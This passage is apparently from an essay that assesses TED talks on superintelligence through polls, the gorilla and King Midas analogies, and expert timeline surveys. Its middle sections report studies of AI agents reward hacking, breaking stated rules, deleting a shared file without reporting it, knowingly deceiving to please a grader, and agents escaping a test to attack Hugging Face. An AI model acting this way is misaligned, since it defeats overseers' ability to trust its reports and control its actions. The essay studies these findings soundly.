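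Better evidence came two months after the talk, in June 2018, when the polling firm YouGov surveyed a representative sample of Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The survey asked about machines that could do almost all economically useful tasks better than a typical person, which is well short of superintelligence. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that answers were split and that 12% of respondents expected such machines to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly to the point of extinction.

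More recent polls are less favourable to AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. Roser compared five American surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in each.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
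| Tegmark | 2017 | 14,866 volunteers | Do you want superintelligence? | "Most" did, he said |
| Center for the Governance of AI | June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop roughly human-level AI? | 31% for, 27% against |
| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe |
| Pew, in Roser | June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | How do you feel about more AI in daily life? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% the reverse |
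| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People elsewhere are more positive about AI in general. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

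Most of these pollsters asked about current AI or the pace of its development, and a person can think AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence one day. Only Tegmark's institute asked about superhuman AI directly. The 64% in its 2025 poll include people who would accept the technology once scientists agree that it is safe, and Tegmark was recommending a safe superintelligence in 2018. So the polls don't show that Americans reject superintelligence, but they don't support his claim that most people wanted it either.

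He has since claimed the opposite with equal confidence. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from the same 2025 poll, in which 5% wanted such AI as quickly as possible. If so, the other 95% includes everyone who wants it more slowly. He was supporting a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Russell signed the call for a ban as well.

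### Hope and fear

Tegmark shared some of Harris's worries but gave a more hopeful talk. He opened with a universe that "has woken up" after 13.8 billion years and closed with an "age of amazement", whereas Harris had opened by promising his audience something terrifying. Both said that people might get only one chance to build a superintelligent machine properly, and both worried that the wealth it created would go to a few. Tegmark also said that drifting into AGI unprepared would probably be the biggest mistake in human history, and that it could lead to a brutal global dictatorship or to extinction. But he spent only about eight seconds on those two outcomes before describing a future in which everybody is healthy and richer.

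He did this on purpose. He told Wiblin and Keiran Harris that he asks students who come to him for career advice what future excites them. He thought a student who could talk only about getting cancer, being murdered or being hit by a bus would have a terrible career plan, and that society was making the same mistake with its dystopian films and news. The risk of his approach is that listeners who like the future he describes may want to reach it sooner, when Tegmark's advice was to learn to steer first. When he returned to TED in 2023 with *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he said that things had gone even worse than he expected.

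## Do the comparisons with gorillas, ants, rhinos and King Midas hold?

Nobody had seen a superintelligent machine, so the speakers compared it with things their audiences already knew. The comparisons illustrate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The animals illustrate the claim that the more intelligent party ends up in charge, and King Midas illustrates the claim that a powerful servant with a badly chosen objective can ruin its master.

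### The argument behind the animals

All the animal examples are species comparisons, meaning that humans would stand to superintelligence as some animal stands to humans. Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Humans came to control what happens to other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines may one day exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed those animals.
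3. So what happens to humans may come to depend on machines.

The conclusion is only that we might depend on machines, as a well-treated dog depends on its owner. Predicting a disaster requires a further premise about what the machines would be trying to do. Tegmark supplied one when he said of the rhinos that our goals "weren't aligned with theirs".

The idea is much older than TED. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat us kindly because they would need us, but he still recommended destroying them all. Bostrom's book used the gorilla comparison in 2014, and Hawking used the anthill in 2015. In slides for another lecture, Russell asked, "Are gorillas glad they created humans?" and then turned to Wiener's warning and King Midas, much as he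 did at TED.

The comparisons with gorillas, ants and rhinos amount to one piece of evidence, because the same species, humans, did the damage in all three. Among other animals, greater intelligence doesn't seem to bring this kind of control. Chimpanzees eat ants but don't decide the future of ants, and crows don't control pigeons. The human case is enough to prove that a more intelligent species can take control of the others, but we can't infer from it how often that would happen.

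### Gorillas, ants and rhinos

The three animals also met different fates, and a listener who runs them together could miss how much the speakers' warnings differ.

| Animal | What people did | Why | What it would mean for us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Took over much of its habitat, and later protected some of the rest | Farming, mining, hunting, conservation | We survive only if the machines allow it |
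| Ant | Destroyed nests | The nests were in the way | We die as a side effect |
| West African black rhino | Killed all of them | To sell the horn | We die because we have something the machines can use |

Gorillas have survived but lost control over what happens to them. People have hunted them and cleared their forests, but rangers and vets have helped mountain gorillas recover to more than 1,000. Human decisions led to both the harm and the recovery. This fits Russell's gorilla problem well, since a species can regret creating something more intelligent than itself even if it survives.

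Harris uses ants to illustrate indifference. He says that people don't hate ants and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but kill them when putting up a building. In the transcript on digitalcast.jp, he says that the "slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us, but a few sentences later he says that we destroy ants when their presence "seriously conflicts" with one of our goals. People and ants have always had divergent goals, and ants are doing well. By one estimate there are 20 quadrillion of them, or about 2.5 million for each person. Builders destroy only the anthills in their way. For the comparison to end in extinction, the machine's project has to cover more or less everything, like Bostrom's example of a planet turned into a computer.

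Katja Grace, who questioned Bostrom's formula for progress, described another weakness in the ant comparison in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023). Ants could do many useful jobs for us, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, and she argued that we don't hire them mainly because we can't talk to them. A superintelligence could talk to us, so it might find that trade takes fewer resources than conflict. That would help us only as long as we could offer something the machine would need more resources to get by itself.

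Tegmark's rhino example doesn't fit his point so well. According to Amara's transcript, he said that we drove it extinct, but not because we were "evil rhinoceros haters", and that is true. But poachers killed the rhinos deliberately, tracking them down one at a time for their horns, which buyers wanted for traditional medicine and dagger handles. A survey of Cameroon in 2006 found none, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the subspecies extinct in 2011. So the rhino illustrates a machine that has a use for something we have, rather than one that harms us by accident. Anyone who uses the comparison should be able to say what that something is. Bostrom's answer was raw materials, including the atoms in our bodies.

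Tegmark left out that the rhino's survival depended on how people behaved. Most people had nothing against the rhino, and many countries had banned the trade in its horn, but it died out because a few people profited and nobody stopped them. More than 6,000 black rhinos survive elsewhere in Africa, where guards have protected them better, even though the gap in intelligence is the same there.

### People build AI, and nobody built people

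The most obvious objection to the gorilla comparison is that gorillas didn't design us. Their ancestors and ours were the same animals until roughly ten million years ago, and no ape chose which line would get the bigger brain, although Russell said that gorillas' ancestors "did this a few million years ago" (VoiceTube has the passage). AI developers choose the data, the training and the tests, and they can throw away a machine that fails. They can also meet to discuss the risks, which gorillas can do only in Russell's joke, and Tegmark had just held such a meeting at Asilomar.

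Dogs may be a better comparison. Over thousands of years people bred wolves into animals that mostly like us and do as we ask. But the breeders were cleverer than the dogs, and they could always try again with the next litter.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to make the argument work without leaning on an animal. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) he called it the "second species" argument, because humans might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. He found it plausible but thought the usual short version was too vague, so he divided it into four claims:

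1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than people.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

This four-claim argument is more useful than the gorilla comparison because a sceptic can say which claim is wrong. The animal comparisons support only the fourth claim. They are not evidence that AIs will have large-scale goals of their own, or that those goals will be bad. A listener can also find every claim likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which would still be alarming.

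Ngo answers the objection about design by arguing that developers reward behaviour and get whatever motives happened to produce it. The standard example is evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many children and produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Developers have advantages over evolution, because they can test a model, examine its inner workings and train it again. They therefore have real control over training, but this isn't the same as control over goals, and researchers can measure how far the two differ.

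### Drives, rivals and power

LeCun and Zador argue that machines never evolved an instinct to dominate. This is a fair criticism of films, but a weaker one of the species comparison. The poachers killed rhinos for money, not out of an urge to dominate them. Similarly, Russell's robot disables its off switch to make sure it can get the coffee.

The objection also applies to kindness, which evolved too. People protect mountain gorillas and step over ants partly because evolution left us with sympathy that extends to other animals. A machine with no evolved drives would have no lust for power, but it would also lack that sympathy unless somebody managed to train it in.

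Rivalry among many superintelligent machines would protect humans only if some of the machines were on their side. Robin Hanson expected something like this rivalry, with machines made by competing companies keeping one another in check, and LeCun suggested building machines whose only job is to stop other machines. But humans fought one another throughout history and still took over the gorillas' forests, and competition among poachers made things worse for rhinos.

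It also matters whether the machines go wrong independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents built from six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of one another's work. Vaid looked for reward hacking, meaning here cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When Vaid told agents that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

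Suppose a bad plan goes ahead only if three agents in a row all cheat. If each has an independent 33% chance of cheating, the plan goes ahead about 4% of the time. If the chance rises to 94% for the second and third agents because each has seen the previous agent cheat successfully, it goes ahead about 29% of the time (0.33 × 0.94 × 0.94).

Rejecting a cheat didn't undo its influence, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the rest did. Vaid's agents were teammates, though, and a system trained to catch cheats might resist this influence better. The experiments are a reason not to count ten copies of similar software as ten independent guards.

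The last objection is that intelligence alone may not bring power. The most intelligent people, such as the physicist Edward Witten, don't run the world, and a person alone in a forest with an angry gorilla is in danger despite being more intelligent. Humans also owe their power to their numbers, tools and language, and to the accumulated knowledge that weakened Bostrom's comparison with Kanzi.

Ngo's version allows for this. He argued that humans control the world through complex societies and advanced technology, so what matters is whether AIs become better than us at the tasks that sustain both. AIs have some advantages there, since developers can copy a trained model thousands of times and the copies can share what they learn. Ngo thought that whether this would be enough depends on how fast AI develops, how well people understand what it is doing, how carefully they restrict its use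 and how well they coordinate.

The gorilla comparison understates the danger in one respect. People may hand control to AI, as Filip Larsen argued on Physics Forums, whereas gorillas never handed control to humans.

### Two ways to read King Midas

Midas got what he said instead of what he meant. The story reads most naturally as one about a literal-minded servant. Russell's robot that cooks the family cat makes the same sort of mistake.

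The second problem the speakers had in mind doesn't depend on language. It arises when a powerful machine pursues a measure that only partly matches what people value. The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell as saying that the robot "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". A 2020 slide of Russell's says that greater ability makes the problem worse: "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" Russell also argues there that people have been building machines that achieve the machines' objectives, when they should want machines that achieve human objectives.

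Suppose, for example, that Midas needs both gold and food, and that his well-being is the square root of (gold × food). He starts with 10 units of gold and 90 of food. He gives a machine the objective of increasing his gold, and it turns each unit of food into one unit of gold.

| How far the machine gets | Gold (its score) | Food | Midas's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | 10 | 90 | 30 |
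| Weak machine | 30 | 70 | 46 |
| Better machine | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Powerful machine | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited machine | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Up to the middle row, the objective looks excellent. The score rises, Midas is happier, and the machine would pass any test given at that stage. After that, every improvement in the machine makes him worse off. These numbers hold only if gold can't replace food. If Midas could buy food with his gold, he would come to little harm, so a flawed measure is dangerous only when it leaves out something that nothing else can replace.

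A real example appeared four months before Russell's talk. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They gave it no instructions in words that it could misread, only a reward for points, which they assumed would lead it to the finish line. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the program scored about 20% more than human players did, without finishing the race.

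### Don't chatbots know what we mean?

The worry that a robot would not know better than to cook the family cat when the fridge was empty was reasonable in 2017, but it is much less reasonable now. Any leading chatbot will advise against it. Language models have been trained on the kind of writing Russell hoped machines would read, and they have learned a great deal of what people take for granted. This is a good objection to the Midas story as a warning about machines that take instructions too literally.

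It doesn't answer the worry about flawed measures. A student can know what a teacher hopes the class will learn and still copy the answers. Bostrom's machine with the electrodes had the same problem. Russell drew a similar contrast in an interview in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, saying that when you ask a person for coffee, you don't mean it should be "their life's mission".

By 2026 researchers could test whether understanding the rules was enough to make a model follow them. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had given cybersecurity puzzles with explicit rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, which AISI defined as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules prohibited. An automated monitor checked each run, and AISI treated its figures as lower bounds because the monitor could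 miss cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

Some of the models broke rules they had plainly understood. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute warned against concluding that the models meant to deceive anyone in the way a person would, but the argument here needs only the weaker conclusion that a model can represent a rule correctly and still break it.

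Telling models not to cheat greatly reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The models' tendency to cheat was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with the strictest warning. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four of them a warning made the cheating worse.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

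A devious approach helps in security puzzles, so they may exaggerate the problem. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 computer environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

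| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, somebody asked an agent to free space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. This is close to Harris's ant comparison on a very small scale, because the agent deleted the file for being in the way, not out of hostility toward the other team.

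The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily change. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. In 2024, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, whose models did best. Neither the margin of error nor these possible conflicts of interest come close to explaining a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

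The size of that gap is evidence against treating Russell's slide as a law. If better AI always meant worse outcomes, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models in existence, should have been among the worst cheaters, but it cheated least. Developers evidently have some influence over how closely a model keeps to the purpose of a task. But testers can count only the cheating they detect, and a more capable model may be better at hiding it. The scenarios are also short jobs in which a model can do only limited damage, so one that never cheats in them might still do something terrible with real power. Frequent cheating may also reflect no aim beyond finishing the job.

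### Pleasing the grader

Knowing how often a model cheats doesn't explain why it cheats. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to find out whether training teaches models to aim at the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. This is hard to tell from a model's behavior, because a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to please the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

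The researchers therefore set the two against each other. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI behaved, so they gave the models no behavior to imitate.

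In the test that followed, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then do a coding job that it could finish only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

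Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it predicted the grader would reward. In one run, which the researchers chose as an example, the model recalled that the leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It described its plan as "explicit deception", then made the promise and broke it, so a literal reading of the instructions cannot explain what it did.

Promises might be a special case, so Højmark and colleagues also used preferences that don't matter to anyone, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four stages of training, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. The results changed much less when the researchers set any two of the other three against each other. They found a similar shift in a different model that had learned to cheat on its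 tests. The grader's preference moved that model's choice between two ways of writing a loop by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

This is the best evidence so far for the serious version of King Midas, because it separates the measure from the purpose and shows a model following the measure. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The tested versions had no safety training, which may partly explain why Gray Swan found such low rates in some finished products. The experiment also can't establish what a superintelligence would want. Neither study tested whether a model would hold one goal for years and acquire power to achieve it, which is very different from siding with a grader about quotation marks.

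### Could Midas take it back?

Russell told Aristotle's version of the Midas story, in which Midas is left to starve among his riches. In Ovid's version, Midas begs for mercy, and the god who granted his wish tells him to wash the golden touch off in a river. He loses the power to make gold but can eat again.

Wiener's warning, which Russell quoted, is about "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", so it covers only the ending in which Midas cannot undo his wish. When Clark and Amodei saw their boat going round in circles, they could change the reward, and Facebook could stop maximising clicks. So far, people have usually been able to undo such mistakes, as Midas did at the river, though sometimes late. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages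 as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Agents from the test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved.

A flawed objective therefore leads to the catastrophe that Bostrom and Russell described only if the machine is powerful enough to stop people from changing that objective. The gorilla comparison was supposed to show that the machine would be that powerful.

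## How soon did the speakers and their critics expect such machines?

None of the four speakers gave his own date for the arrival of superintelligent AI. Bostrom and Tegmark reported what AI researchers expected, and Harris argued that the date hardly mattered. Many critics disagreed, because they thought such machines were too far off to be worth anyone's time.

### The survey behind "2040 or 2050"

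Bostrom's date of 2040 or 2050, depending on the group asked, came from a survey of what he called some of the world's leading AI experts. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they counted a machine as human-level if it could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In his talk, Bostrom said almost any job, which is a harder test.

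| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two Oxford conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

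Only the most-cited researchers clearly fit Bostrom's description, and just 29 of them replied. More than 40% of the replies came from the Oxford conferences, which he and Müller had organised or hosted. People who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than most researchers to think it is coming. Leaving out the conference replies wouldn't change the date much, since the other groups gave 2048 or 2050, but it would noticeably lower the estimate of harm.

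People who thought the idea was silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, told Müller and Bostrom that even writing it was "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

The median also doesn't show how unsure the respondents were. They typically gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075, and about one in six said they would never be 90% sure. Bostrom told the audience that such machines could arrive much later or sooner, and that nobody really knows.

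Peter Haas, summarising the talk for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that Bostrom expected superintelligence by 2040 or 2050, but those dates were for human-level machines. In answer to a separate survey question, the most-cited researchers gave superintelligence a 5% chance of following within two years of human-level machines and a 50% chance within thirty. Most of the experts surveyed therefore didn't share Bostrom's prediction that AI would quickly pass human level, like a train rushing straight through Humanville Station.

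### Tegmark's "within decades"

Tegmark based his estimate of "within decades" on recent surveys of AI researchers, and took it to mean "within the lifetime of many of us" (Amara transcript). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the best-known survey at the time, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. On average, the respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" within 45 years, or by about 2061.

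That supports Tegmark, but another figure in the same survey doesn't. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answer should have been about the same as for tasks, but it was 122 years, which is 77 years longer. The respondents can't have had a firm idea of the date if a change of wording could move it that far.

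Their forecasts also varied by where they had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an average of 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74. Seniority and number of citations made no difference, though one would expect them to if expertise made people better at forecasting AI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, ran a similar survey in 2017 and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. He also surveyed readers of an article about a poker-playing program, who gave 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In late 2019 Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, got 2060 from another group of researchers. So Tegmark reported the surveys fairly, but individual answers varied much more than the overall survey results.

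Researchers had been less hopeful in 2006. At a conference that year for AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, four in five chose either "more than 50 years" or "never".

### "More than 25 years"

Rodney Brooks, Tegmark's example of a doubter, estimated "well over 100 years" in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, and added, "Maybe many hundred years." But Brooks had rewritten the magazine's question to ask about machines as intelligent and as conscious as people. A machine could do every job on Earth without being conscious, and Harris had said on stage that the danger didn't depend on consciousness. In 2018, the author Martin Ford collected 18 guesses from AI researchers for a book that Packt published. Brooks's guess was the latest, 2200, and the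 inventor Ray Kurzweil's was the earliest, 2029.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In March 2016 he had the American association of AI researchers (AAAI) send one question to 193 of its fellows, who are people with long records of important work in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the 80 replies:

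| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a category that included 92.5% of the fellows' answers. He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

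One of those fellows, Stuart Russell, had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had taken that answer to mean he wasn't worried. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. That group gave 29 replies, so more than half means about fifteen people.

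Russell and Dafoe, a political scientist, also argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even human-level machines more than 25 years away, so most people would put superintelligence later still. Bostrom thought his respondents' dates were too early, and he wrote in his book that its argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell added that if a danger more than 25 years off were not worth mentioning, people should also stop talking about climate change.

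Another problem with Etzioni's poll is that it had fellows choose a box rather than give a probability. Suppose all 80 had thought there was a 25% chance of superintelligence in the 25 years to 2041. Each would have chosen a later date or "never" as the most likely answer, and Etzioni could then have reported that 100% of experts thought it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

The reply went too far in places as well. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable", but a fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might have thought it only likely. They also recalled that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was too pessimistic, but the founders of AI made the opposite mistake when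 they promised human-level machines within a few decades of 1956.

In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

### Overpopulation on Mars

Harris said the most common reason people gave for not worrying was that superintelligence was probably 50 or 100 years away. He quoted an unnamed researcher as saying that worrying about AI safety was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He called this the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it."

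Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the risk of AI turning evil to pollution on Mars in a February 2015 interview that appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and pollution there might be killing them. If someone asked how he could not care about those deaths, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

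Ng used the line repeatedly. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng said it about "killer robots" at a conference three months before Harris's talk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Ng used overcrowding on Alpha Centauri as his example at a machine-learning conference. Harris's version, about "AI safety", makes Ng sound more careless than he was, since he was mocking the idea of evil machines, not efforts to make machines safe.

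Harris called it "a total non sequitur" to dismiss the risk because superintelligence was far off. He argued that it would come eventually, and said twice that "we have no idea how long it will take" to create the conditions for building it safely. He also argued that 50 years isn't long, showing it as a chart of months marked with how long people had had the iPhone and how long *The Simpsons* had been on television.

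Harris then used the alien message he had borrowed from Russell: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." He thought this message would make us feel more urgency than we do about AI. In the article Russell had written with Hawking and Tegmark two years earlier, humanity replies that the aliens should call when they get here and that we'll leave the lights on.

The alien comparison is a good argument against dismissing a danger because it is 50 years away. But the aliens are certain to come in a known year, and nobody on Earth can slow their ship, whereas people decide how fast to build AI. Ng could also have used the comparison to support his own view, because it would be hard to know what to do in the first year if the message contained nothing about what the aliens were like or what they wanted.

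### When is it too early to start?

Harris was asking how long the safety work would take, and Ng was asking whether anyone could usefully begin it. Both questions matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive any time between 10 and 90 years from now, and that making it safe takes 30 years of good work. Suppose also that for the first 20 years nobody knows what the machines will look like, so work done then may be less useful.

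| When work starts | Value of each early year | Work finished in | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | A full year's progress | Year 30 | 25% |
| Now | A tenth of a year's progress | Year 48 | 47.5% |
| In 20 years | None | Year 50 | 50% |

If early work is as useful as later work, waiting doubles the risk of being too late. If it is only a tenth as useful, starting early makes little difference and the money might do more good elsewhere. Waiting is also fairly safe if the work takes only a year or two and people can tell in advance that the machines are coming.

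Others had argued before Harris that the date is beside the point, although he said that "no one seems to notice" this. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still called for research to begin, on the grounds that the work would take several decades, including the time countries and companies would need to coordinate.

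Many researchers were closer to Ng's view. Grace and her colleagues showed their respondents Russell's argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous and asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now. The blog Slate Star Codex reported that 63% thought it less valuable than other problems in the field and about 8% thought it more valuable. In the same survey, 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority than it had, which is compatible with thinking other problems more valuable to work on.

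In hindsight, Ng had a point about technical work. Companies went on to build chatbots, which don't work like the robot in Russell's off-switch theorem. Some of the most informative experiments on those chatbots, such as the one that taught copies of o3 what their grader rewarded, were impossible before the models existed. Bostrom had said in 2015 that some of the control problem might have to wait. But agreements between governments and rules about who may inspect a laboratory depend much less on how the machine works, and they can take as long to arrange as the technical work takes to do.

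### What forecasters expected in 2026

The dates that panels of experts give have changed surprisingly little after ten years of progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's strict definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

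The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it would not happen this century, the experts thought it more likely than not by about 2057. In 2016, researchers gave a similar date, 2061, for machines that could do every task, though the definitions differ.

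The same panel's near-term forecast was too slow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert and finds the longest that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had doubled in under three weeks, and less than one and a half further doublings would bring it to the eight hours that the experts expected by 2030.

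A new result can come out at any time, so a single jump isn't a trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI itself and saw no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year.

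If the panel's 2050 forecast assumed the old pace of progress, doubling that pace would cut the remaining 24 years to 12 and bring AGI in 2038. But Lorica also reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method of analysis, which would put AGI anywhere from 2048 to 2034. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, which would give 2043. The panel may already have expected some acceleration, and success on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of success on the vaguer work that makes up most jobs. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

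Individual forecasters have changed their minds more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several of them and finds that only one moved his date closer in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it closer.

### Which statements have lasted?

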